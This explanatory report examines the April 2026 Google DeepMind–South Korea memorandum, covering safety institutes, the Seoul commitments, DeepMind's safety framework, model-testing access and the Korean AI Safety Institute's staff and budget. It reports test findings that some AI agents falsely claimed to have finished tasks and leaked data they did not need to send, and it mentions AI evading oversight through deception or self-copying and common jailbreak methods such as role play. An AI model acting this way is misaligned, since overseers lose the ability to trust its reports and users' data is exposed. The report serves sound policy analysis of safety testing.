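# AI safety provisions in the April 2026 agreement between Google DeepMind and South Korea

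## Safety institutes, company safety frameworks and the 2024 Seoul commitments

On 27 April 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence. Most of the cooperation concerns science and the training of young researchers. A smaller part covers research on keeping advanced AI models from doing harm, and contact with Korea's AI Safety Institute, a state-funded body that tests such models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) covers safety in one sentence, in which the company cites promises it made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and undertakes to work with the institute "on research and best practices". Neither side appears to have published the memorandum, so it is unclear how much it commits either of them to do. That depends on what Google had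 already promised and on what a Korean tester would get to see.

### Why a memorandum

A memorandum of understanding, or MOU, is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together. Courts normally cannot enforce one. (Strictly, the title settles nothing: a paper headed "memorandum" can bind if the parties word it like a contract, which is why lawyers tend to add a clause denying it.)

Governments and AI companies have reasons to prefer an MOU to a contract or a law. A contract has to state who delivers what, by when, and what happens if they fail, which is impossible for tests and models that do not exist yet. A law binds every developer, but legislatures are slow, and a country may struggle to enforce its rules on a company with laboratories and executives elsewhere. An MOU needs no vote and usually no budget. Ministers can also time it to a visit, and the Korean MOU came on the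 day that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, met President Lee Jae-myung in Seoul. The company gets goodwill and a say in how a government tests its products, and can withdraw with few legal consequences.

The drawback of such documents is that they are vague. When Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, the two planned a later working-level meeting to settle the details, as IANS reported in *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The value of a document like this depends largely on what officials and engineers do with it at the later meetings.

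### The institutes and their network

Technical staff at a government safety institute study what advanced AI models can do and how they fail. They write and run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. They also do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm. Most institutes have no legal power to demand a model from its developer, so they depend on what companies agree to give them.

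The first safety institutes resulted from the AI summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), a Google DeepMind post, listed them among the summit's concrete results, along with a joint declaration and an international scientific report on AI risk. Four large developers also agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. Six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

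Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, whose text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers issued a more practical statement on the second day. Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* that the signatories planned for their institutes to share good practice and test data, and to work towards compatible testing guidelines across countries.

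That plan became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair and Korea as one of ten members. Korea's AI Safety Institute says the network works on the risks of synthetic content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for the most advanced ones. It also describes the network's early joint tests. In the first, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. In the second, they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, on harmful content and on hacking. The lessons were mostly about testing itself. Human scoring is partly subjective, translated test questions are imperfect, and automatic grading has limits. These findings are modest, but they matter to Korea because a safeguard that works in English may not work in Korean, and a bad translation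 can hide the difference.

The network had no settled chair from the Paris summit of February 2025 until July. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* sets out the change. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), its parent agency, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

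In July 2026 the network, still with ten members, met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside testers and covers choosing a test that fits the question, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper logs. The network plans to give particular attention next to tests of AI agents. Korea therefore already had a forum for agreeing on test methods before it signed with Google DeepMind, but the forum's published work concerns method and does not give any institute access to unreleased models.

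### The promises made at Seoul

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google DeepMind cites as the background to its work with Korea. Companies made the commitments, and the British and Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu and two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records in an update notice that more had joined by February 2025.

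In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the central promise is to set risk thresholds. Each signatory agreed to define the threshold at which a severe risk from one of its models would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to check how close its models come to that threshold, and to explain how it was chosen. If no measure could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish all this before the next summit, in France, in a safety framework, which is a developer's written rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

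The wording on outside testing is much looser. The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. When assessing risk, they "should" also consider results from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable, "as appropriate". They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would raise risks or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again as appropriate. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments, so a company may answer that none do.

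The commitments define a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, as Fortune (2025) pointed out in a later dispute over the same clause. The Korean government co-hosted the summit and announced the commitments, but they give it no special standing towards Google. Its institute could receive information if Google chose to treat it as a "trusted actor", or carry out testing if Washington considered it suitable, but Korea cannot insist on either. By their own terms, the commitments are voluntary, and they provide for no inspector or penalty.

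An MOU with Korea could in principle fill that gap by turning a general promise to unnamed trusted actors into a specific promise to a named institute. This is probably the most charitable reading of Google DeepMind's sentence about "following" the Seoul commitments.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The idea of a company safety framework slightly predates the Seoul summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces it to its own 2023 proposal, which the first company policy followed that September. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, and its second on 4 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, ten days before the Korean signing. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for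 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest version in late September.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people; and a combined area for AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. In each area the company defines one or more "critical capability levels", abilities that could contribute to severe harm without countermeasures. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in two of the areas, for harm that is significant but less than severe.

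For cyber attacks, for example, a model reaches the critical level if it gives attackers enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without any generative AI. The company puts no figure on "severe", so deciding whether a model has reached that level requires judgment.

Before first releasing a new frontier model (one of the company's most capable) outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations." They test the model on tasks drawn from specific attack scenarios and try to give it the software tools and extra computing time that a real attacker might add, because testing the model without them can understate its abilities. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, in case a model reaches that level between full assessments. Later versions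 of the same model get a new full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the reasoning in the earlier one.

If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves applying safeguards. It can also involve raising the alert threshold if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off.

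At the critical level, two sets of measures apply. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by outsiders or insiders. The other limits misuse by customers through refusal training, monitoring, checks on users and fixes for known ways around the safeguards. Staff test these defences by attacking them, then write a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before the model is released outside the company. In judging the risk, the company may consider what rivals already offer, because releasing Google's model adds less harm if a competitor's public model is as dangerous and less well guarded. This is a reasonable point about marginal risk, but it also means the company's standard can fall when the rest of the industry is careless.

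In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for now, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting a release is one of the measures in the framework, which counts a small private deployment as less risky than a public one.

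Google DeepMind's framework involves governments only at a late stage. The company "aims" to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. But if the company's own reviewers conclude that the safeguards are good enough, the condition is not met and the company need not tell any government anything under this clause. The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tracked levels and the stricter security but found that the framework "relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". That seems right, given the wording of the disclosure clause. An agreement with a government could supply some of the missing outside check, depending on what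 the company shares.

### What a company can hand over

Companies can most easily share information about their methods, such as how they design tests, where they set thresholds and which safeguards they use. A government institute can use this information to judge whether a company's approach makes sense, spot risks the company has left out and improve its own tests, but not to check whether the company's results are true. Google DeepMind describes its work with Korea as "research and best practices", which could involve sharing only information about methods, though the phrase does not exclude more.

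Access to a released model lets the institute run its own tests and compare the results with the company's published figures. The network's joint exercises worked this way. This is useful for Korea because its testers can try attacks in Korean that the developer may never have tried. They test the model as customers use it, with the safeguards on. Because the model is already public, a serious finding can lead to a fix but cannot prevent the release, and anyone who wants to misuse the model already has access to it.

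Pre-release access means that an outside tester can use a model before the public gets it. The tests may be the same as those run after release, but the company can still respond to the results by delaying the release, adding safeguards or narrowing the group of users. How useful this access is depends on practical terms, such as whether testers get three days or six weeks, and whether the version they test is close to the one released. Even with early access, a refusal can be hard to interpret. If a tester asks the model to break into a simulated company network and it refuses, that is evidence that the safeguard held against that request, but it gives almost no information about whether the model could have done it.

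To find that out, the tester needs access to the model with safeguards removed, either a version without the refusal training or one with the surrounding filters switched off. This gives the best view of the model's underlying ability, which thresholds like the cyber one are about. Such access matters even if customers will only use the model with its safeguards on, because users find ways around them and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. Google DeepMind gives this second risk as a reason for protecting its weights. A tester with access to both versions can also measure how much protection the safeguards add. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards in separate chapters, and has sections on independent external testing in the weapons, cyber and manipulation areas.

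A company can decide separately when to give a safety institute access to a model and whether that version has safeguards. A government learns the most from testing an unreleased model without safeguards, but this access is also the hardest to get, because the company must trust the institute's staff and computer security with something it would not sell to anyone.

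## What Google DeepMind and the Korean science ministry agreed on safety

The ministry says it and Google DeepMind agreed in April to do safety research together and discuss how to test models. Neither has said publicly that the agreement gives Korean testers this kind of access.

### The signing

Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who heads the science ministry, signed the agreement for Korea, and Demis Hassabis signed for Google DeepMind. They signed it at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the company's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the ministry emphasized the match's tenth anniversary. The agreement's three parts are joint research on AI for science and technology, the training of AI talent, and the responsible use of AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*.

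The science part of the agreement supports K-Moonshot, a government programme. According to Yi's *Google to open AI campus in Korea* (2026), the programme aims to raise Korea's research productivity to fifth in the world by 2030 and apply AI to twelve national missions by 2035. Google also promised to open an AI campus in its Seoul offices for work with Korean researchers and start-ups. It is the first such campus outside Britain, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026).

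The third part of the memorandum covers safety. The memorandum is apparently unpublished, so the best evidence of its safety terms is the ministry's announcement, as newspapers reported it. Two English reports from the same newspaper list the same items: joint research on safety frameworks, joint research on safeguards for AI models, and talks on testing methods that involve Korea's AI Safety Institute. The earlier report, Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*, has "safety mechanisms" where the later one has "safeguards". A single English word is weak evidence of the terms, because the later report carries a notice that AI translation helped to produce it and gives the minister's name in three different forms.

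### Research on safety frameworks

If the ministry uses "safety framework" in the same sense as the Seoul commitments, Korean researchers would study Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with the people who wrote it. They could ask how much harm counts as "severe" in the cyber area, or how far below the critical level the company sets its alert threshold. Google could answer these questions without giving anyone access to a model. Answering them would still be a concession, because the company now makes these judgments internally.

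The research could also be meant for Samsung Electronics and Naver, the Korean signatories of the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind could teach those companies, or the officials who read their documents, what it has learned from revising its own framework. Korea would benefit but would learn little about Google's models.

Or the ministry may have meant a government framework, a Korean procedure for deciding which models to test and what to do with the results. Some of the wording supports this reading. The announcement mentions frameworks twice, once as a subject of joint research and again in the talks that involve the institute. In its account of those talks, the later Asia Business Daily report describes the two sides as "building" frameworks. Financial News also says the memorandum covers building an AI safety framework. But "joint research" would be an odd name for helping a ministry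 write its rules.

The phrase "joint research" is vague and could cover anything from a long project with shared data to one co-written discussion paper. Google DeepMind's research memorandum with the British institute is more specific. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. No comparable list has appeared for Korea.

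### Research on model safeguards

In research on safeguards, Korean researchers could test whether a model's refusal training works as well in Korean as in English. They would write harmful requests in natural Korean, pair them with English requests of the same meaning, run both sets several times and count how often the model complies. They would then try common ways around refusals, such as role play or splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces.

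A released model is enough for that, but not for finding out why a safeguard failed. The model may have misinterpreted the Korean, or a filter around the model may have missed it. To tell which, the researchers need Google to switch the filter off or share its logs. Google also has to make the repair, so the value of this research to Korea depends heavily on whether Google's engineers take part or just receive a report at the end.

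The same AI system can get different safety results in Korean and in English, according to a November 2026 interview with Kim Myung-joo, who directs Korea's AI Safety Institute (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). Google DeepMind could presumably hire Korean speakers to look into this, but working with the institute, which already runs such tests, would save it time.

At the signing, Bae pointed to Anthropic's model Mythos as a sign of how deeply AI was moving into hacking and security, and said he looked forward to joint research with Google DeepMind on safe use, Asia Business Daily reported. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations that month, citing a leap in its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). DigitalToday also quotes Bae as hoping for research "to reduce the risks when AI is used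 incorrectly". Both remarks are mainly about misuse by people, and neither mentions AI escaping human control, which Google's framework also covers.

If the two sides do take up hacking, they will find it awkward to work on together. A request to find a flaw in a program may be worded the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, so a good safeguard has to consider who is asking. Research on that involves account checks and customer data, which Google will probably guard more closely than a list of test questions.

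In a prepared statement that the ministry released with its announcement, Hassabis also spoke of partnering with Korea to establish safeguards.

### Talks on testing methods

The two sides promised only to discuss testing. DigitalToday describes the subject as "evaluation and testing methodologies", to be discussed "in connection with" the AI Safety Institute. The institute's June memorandum with OpenAI is an example of what such talks can cover. DigitalToday reported that the institute and OpenAI will share knowledge and best practices on evaluation methods and benchmarks for particular high-risk fields.

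The most useful subject to work on with Google DeepMind would probably be testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kim said in his interview that a tester learns too little from an agent's answers and has to watch it work through a whole task in a simulated environment. In a hacking test, that means following the model as it finds a weakness, gets into the system and reaches its target. Such tests run for a long time and testers have to repeat them, so they use a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind's staff could draw on their own tests to tell the institute which tasks were too easy, which tools a model needs to show its full ability, and how many repeats are enough. Published guidance, such as the international network's, is more general.

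If the institute copies Google's tests, it may also copy whatever Google overlooked, and agreement between their results will be weaker evidence than it seems. Sharing the institute's own methods with Google is also risky, because a developer that knows exactly how a government will test its model can tune the model to pass, even without meaning to. The institute would do well to discuss methods openly but keep some of its test questions private.

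Talks on methods are easy to start, which may be why the ministry linked the institute to this item in particular.

### How the accounts differ

Google DeepMind's post says much less about safety than the ministry's announcement. Its one sentence on the subject does not mention frameworks, safeguards or testing, while five science tools, including the protein model AlphaFold and the weather model WeatherNext, each get a separate entry. The wording on safety is firmer than on some other plans. The company says it "will collaborate" with the institute, but it is only "exploring" several of the science projects and the student internships.

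Press reports also vary in which details they include. KPL's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026), which carries a story from the Korean news agency Yonhap, mentions the joint research but not the institute or the meeting schedule.

| | Asia Business Daily | DigitalToday | KPL | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research on safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Research" |
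| Joint research on safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Research" |
| Talks on testing methods | Yes | Yes | No | "Best practices" |
| Role of the AI Safety Institute | Takes part in talks on frameworks and testing | Linked to talks on testing | None given | Google DeepMind's partner |
| Joint working group | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meeting schedule | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The accounts are compatible, since "research and best practices" is broad enough to include everything on the ministry's list, but they differ on who Google DeepMind's partner is. In the ministry's version, the ministry and the company do the joint research, and the institute takes part in the talks. In the company's version, the institute is the partner for all of the safety work. The company's version is probably closer to what would happen in practice, because the ministry's AI testers work at the institute. But the institute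 did not sign the April agreement, so any role it has depends on the ministry and the company.

Hassabis gave a third description at the ceremony, saying that on AI safety the company planned discussions on "international standards and various necessary procedures". This is vaguer than the ministry's list and includes no research.

Korean journalists seem to have treated the agreement mainly as a science agreement. When the government signed with Anthropic in June, 김 (2026), in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*, distinguished the government's foreign partners by their strengths, citing Google DeepMind's research capacity and Anthropic's emphasis on safety. But the article opens by counting Google DeepMind among the partners in safety and security.

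### The talk of international standards

Hassabis had also discussed standards with President Lee Jae-myung earlier that day. According to Yi, Lee told him that the safe use of AI requires international principles or standards and that the existing ones are inadequate. Hassabis agreed and said that competition between companies and the rivalry between the United States and China made such norms hard to establish. He said that Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore urgently needed to work together on a broader framework and on safety measures.

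The choice of countries makes some sense because all three have technical staff and an interest in rules that neither Washington nor Beijing dictates. Korea's AI Safety Institute has already studied agent safety with a Singaporean research institution, as Kim mentioned in November. The company should benefit too, since it sells everywhere and Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that developers do not have to repeat similar tests in each one.

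Google DeepMind already had a memorandum with Britain, and on 20 May 2026, about three weeks after the Seoul signing, Google and Singapore announced a separate agreement. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) describes it as covering public services, workforce skills, business innovation and a secure ecosystem. These separate agreements do not give the three governments a common standard. The governments could end up with slightly different understandings of what Google will share, unless their institutes exchange information.

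After the signing, the two sides held a roundtable with experts. Of the four experts named in press reports, only the chief technology officer of AIM Intelligence, a Korean AI safety company, came from the safety field. The others were two professors who work on biology and drug development and the director of the National Science AI Research Center, a government centre that was about to open. The discussion reportedly covered scientific discovery and joint projects with Google DeepMind. The reports name nobody from the AI Safety Institute, although their guest lists may be incomplete.

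### The working group and its meetings

The ministry and Google DeepMind said they would form a joint working group to carry out the agreement. The group would meet by video every quarter and in person once a year to discuss projects and plans.

The schedule covers the whole agreement, so safety has to share the agenda with the science projects, researcher exchanges, internships, the campus and a proposed "global AI hub" in Korea. The ministry listed the hub next to the safety items without saying what it would do. Safety could easily get little time on each call. Much also depends on who attends, because partnership managers and ministry officials can keep projects moving but cannot settle how to score a hacking test. The two sides have not said who the members are, whether the institute has a seat, or whether safety will have its own subgroup.

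### What no account mentions

No account of the agreement mentions pre-release access to Google's models. This is the most important omission, and the agreement probably does not provide such access either. Both parties publicized access for science. Google DeepMind's post offers Korean researchers its "most advanced AI for Science models", and Hassabis repeated the offer at the ceremony. If he had also agreed to let the institute test new Gemini models before release, the ministry would have had strong reason to announce it. In his November interview, Kim said the institute still had to secure pre-release access through diplomacy and changes to the rules. He said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test their models. He was speaking of developers in general, but he probably would not have said this if one of the largest had already agreed to give the institute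 access.

No account specifies whether the two sides will publish their results or what they must keep confidential, either. These terms matter most when the research succeeds. If the institute finds a way around one of Google's safeguards, the company will reasonably want time to fix it before anyone discloses it. Without a deadline, though, that delay can last indefinitely, and Korean users would never hear of the problem.

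Neither side has announced a budget or staff for the safety work. The only headcount given that day was for researchers Google might send to Korea. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, told reporters that Hassabis had agreed to "actively consider" sending some, but also that Hassabis had instantly accepted a request for at least ten. The two statements do not quite match, and nobody has said that any of the ten would work on safety.

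The accounts also omit how long the agreement lasts and what happens if it produces nothing. Memorandums normally carry no penalty for that, and an end date would be more useful anyway, because someone would then have to decide whether the work was worth renewing.

Some of these terms may well be in the memorandum even though the reports don't mention them. Yonhap's story, for example, left out the AI Safety Institute, which other reports of the same announcement included. A press office would likely skip clauses on duration and confidentiality. A budget or a plan to publish would have been more newsworthy, so its absence from the reports is probably stronger evidence that the memorandum doesn't include one.

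### Since April

If the quarterly schedule runs from the signing, the first two meetings were due in late July and late October 2026. The third is due in late January 2027, and the first in-person meeting is due by late April. If the schedule runs from the day the parties set up the working group, the dates are later. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a meeting, a joint safety project or a result.

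That is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, since officials rarely announce a video call. But the science ministry does publicise such meetings when it wants to. It signed a memorandum on AI chips with the American company AMD in July 2026, and by 4 November *과기정통부, AMD와 AI 반도체 협력 본격화…운영위 정기 개최* (박, 2026) had reported a meeting of the joint steering committee and a plan to hold such meetings regularly. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google DeepMind, because the AMD committee met in person during a company event in Seoul, which was easy for the press to cover.

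Kim's interview is a further hint that the institute had not finished a joint project with Google DeepMind. Among the institute's achievements he listed safety tests for the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, assessments of AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly put them to use, and the study with the Singaporean institution, but nothing with Google DeepMind. He may not have listed everything in an interview, but a finished project with Google would have been an obvious thing to mention.

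Hassabis, who signed the agreement as Google DeepMind's chief executive, gave up that job in August to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the research organisation, according to 김 (2026), in *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*. The change could help the Korean work, because Hassabis was to spend more of his time on AI's effects on society, including regulation and industry standards, which he and Lee had discussed. It could also hurt, because the researchers whose time the work would need now answer to someone else, in a reorganisation meant to tie research more closely to products. Google also decided to merge Google DeepMind's non-technical support teams into its headquarters, according to 박 (2026), in *구글, 딥마인드 일부 조직 본사 흡수…AI 개발·수익화 속도*. Those teams may include the people who manage partnerships with governments.

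There are some signs of progress on the science part. On 20 May, ZDNet Korea ran a story with a headline about government talks on adopting AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist, two of the tools in Google DeepMind's post. 김 lists the story as related reading. For safety, the next likely place to look is a national master plan that the ministry aimed to finish in December 2026. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) reports that from October the ministry consulted a group of about 25 people from Korean and foreign AI companies, public bodies, and universities or similar institutions. Any results from the research on safety frameworks should be useful for that plan.

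A more basic problem with the calendar is that Google releases models much faster than the working group meets. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Seven weeks is about half the time between quarterly meetings. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Google held back from the general public, came out nine weeks after the first meeting was due and four weeks before the second. Quarterly calls are frequent enough for choosing research topics, but to examine a particular model before its release, the institute would need someone at Google to notify it when the model is ready. Neither side has mentioned such an arrangement.

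## What Korea's AI Safety Institute and AI Basic Act bring to the agreement

Even if Google told the institute about each new model, somebody in Korea would have to test it, and only six people at the institute do that kind of work. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives the science ministry some powers over large developers, whether or not they have signed an agreement. The April agreement adds nothing if it only covers what the ministry can already demand under the Act.

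### The institute and its tasks

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications under the science ministry. Its staff in Seongnam, south of Seoul, test Korean and foreign models for hacking ability, national-security risks and independent action by agents. They demonstrated the platform they use for these tests to the Electronic Times in autumn 2026.

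The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists the institute's main tasks as deciding which AI risks need management at the national level, developing ways to measure them, running the evaluations, and building the test data and tools. Its examples of national-level risks are models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers both areas, so the two sides should at least agree on which risks concern them.

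The institute does not license models and cannot stop a release. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 in November 2026 that it supplies evidence and that companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or limit its dangerous functions. He also said the institute cannot do every evaluation itself and wants specialist companies to take over some fields.

Part of the institute's work has little to do with frontier models. It plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI, and since 12 November 80 volunteers have been sending in errors and risky cases for its staff to verify. This work is useful, but it could easily take up a small organisation's time.

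### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute's most detailed published evaluation is a joint test with Singapore's AI safety institute, run in the first half of 2026. The two institutes tested whether an AI agent leaks sensitive data while doing an ordinary job. The agent received normal instructions, so any leak would be its own mistake, whereas most data-leak tests involve an attacker who tries to trick the model.

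The testers gave agents tasks to carry out with software tools, and checked separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it handled the data properly. For example, if a manager asks an agent to send a customer a delivery date and it also sends the customer's whole file, it has done the job but failed the safety test. An agent can also fail by opening files it did not need, even if it sends nothing.

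According to ZDNet Korea, which covered the report in June 2026, the testers found many cases in which an agent did its task well but handled the data unsafely. Some agents also claimed to have finished a task when they had not run the tool it required. Testers therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account and have to check the record of what it did.

The institute published the report on 15 June with detailed figures and recommendations, but labelled the models A, B, C instead of naming them. Other testers can learn from the method, but a Korean company choosing an agent cannot tell which one to avoid, and outsiders cannot check later whether the developer has fixed the problem.

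This is probably the best evidence of what the institute could offer Google DeepMind. The institute had designed a test around a realistic failure, run it with a foreign partner and reported unflattering results.

### Forty-two models and very few scores

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, or about one every twelve days. At that pace, most of the evaluations probably consisted of prepared questions with largely automatic scoring, since a serious attempt to get past a model's safeguards can take weeks. In May 2026 the institute published the models' names and the kinds of test, but no scores.

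The ministry confirmed to Money Today in August that the institute did none of these tests before a model's release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). The institute's assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly do not necessarily contradict this, because an organisation can have a system checked before adopting it even if the underlying model is already public.

Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 is the only commercial model the institute has named in published results. The institute evaluated it with TTA, a Korean technology standards association. The ministry announced the results in December 2025 and said that Kanana had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, which makes them a fairly low standard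 for comparison.

In June 2026 the institute decided to publish more. Kim said it would disclose as much as possible of future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and that it might hide some models' names at a company's request. This is a real change from previous practice, but Google could presumably still block publication of evaluations of its models, unless the April agreement has its own rule on publication.

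It is unclear why the institute kept its scores private for so long. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that it probably feared exposing the gap between foreign models and the Korean models developed under the ministry's programme. That is speculation, but the ministry does have a conflict of interest, because it funds the Korean models and also oversees the institute that tests them.

The ministry considers Korea ahead of most countries in publishing such evaluations. It told Money Today that Britain had published only two, both joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore and several others had published none. The ministry must have been using a narrow definition, because the same article describes a published British test of an OpenAI model. CAISI, the US testing body, also tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and published the results.

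### Staff, computers and money

The best figures on the institute's resources come from Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling Democratic Party lawmaker on the National Assembly's science committee, who obtained them from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026) reported them on 28 September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The institute's evaluation office has seven people, six who run the technical tests and one who handles law and standards.

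| | Budget, billion won | Multiple of Korea's | Staff | Planned staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 8.9 | 1 | 6 technical evaluators | None given |
| United States | About 23.2 | 2.6 | 34 | 80 |
| Japan | Over 80 | Over 9 | 31 | 60 this year, about 200 in the long run |
| United Kingdom | About 121.6 | 13.7 | About 200, of whom over 100 technical | None given |

The British institute's budget is almost fourteen times the Korean institute's, at roughly $80 million against $6 million. Korean reports put the British institute's staff at either 200, which counts everyone, or over 100, which counts only technical staff. The second figure is the better comparison with Korea's six.

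Even that comparison is a little unfair to Korea, though no plausible correction would close a gap this large. Some of the British technical staff do research rather than evaluations, while the Korean figure covers a single office. The Japanese budget figure also covers broader related spending, which the government raised through a supplementary budget.

The American figures are more encouraging for Korea. CAISI has 34 people and less than three times the Korean budget, yet five leading developers give it models before release. A tester's size evidently matters much less to developers than whether it belongs to the government of the country where they are headquartered, an advantage Korea cannot gain by spending more.

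The institute has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office said these were too few to properly test the largest models or models without safeguards. The shortage matters less for Gemini, which runs on Google's computers, so a Korean tester needs little more than an account and the money to pay for use. A model with downloadable weights has to run on the institute's servers. One with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight, which may be more than a single server has.

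So the shortage of servers hinders work with Google less than it hinders tests of open Chinese models. For that work with Google, the institute still needs computers to run simulated networks for agents to attack and other models that grade the answers. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

For 2027, the ministry has proposed spending 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust, up 36 per cent. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported the figures from data that another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, had obtained. The proposal covers far more than the institute, including work on deepfakes and ethics. If the institute's own budget grew at the same rate, it would reach about 12.1 billion won, a tenth of the British institute's current budget.

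The same data show 6.149 trillion won for models, computing and data, which is 224 times the safety figure. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. These ratios are somewhat misleading, because safety tests need fewer chips than training does, and a single purchase of servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won of the total. Without that purchase the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Giving the institute a sum equal to one per cent of the purchase could be a cheap remedy, since it would be more than four times the institute's annual budget, but nobody seems to have promised it a share.

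### Ambitions abroad

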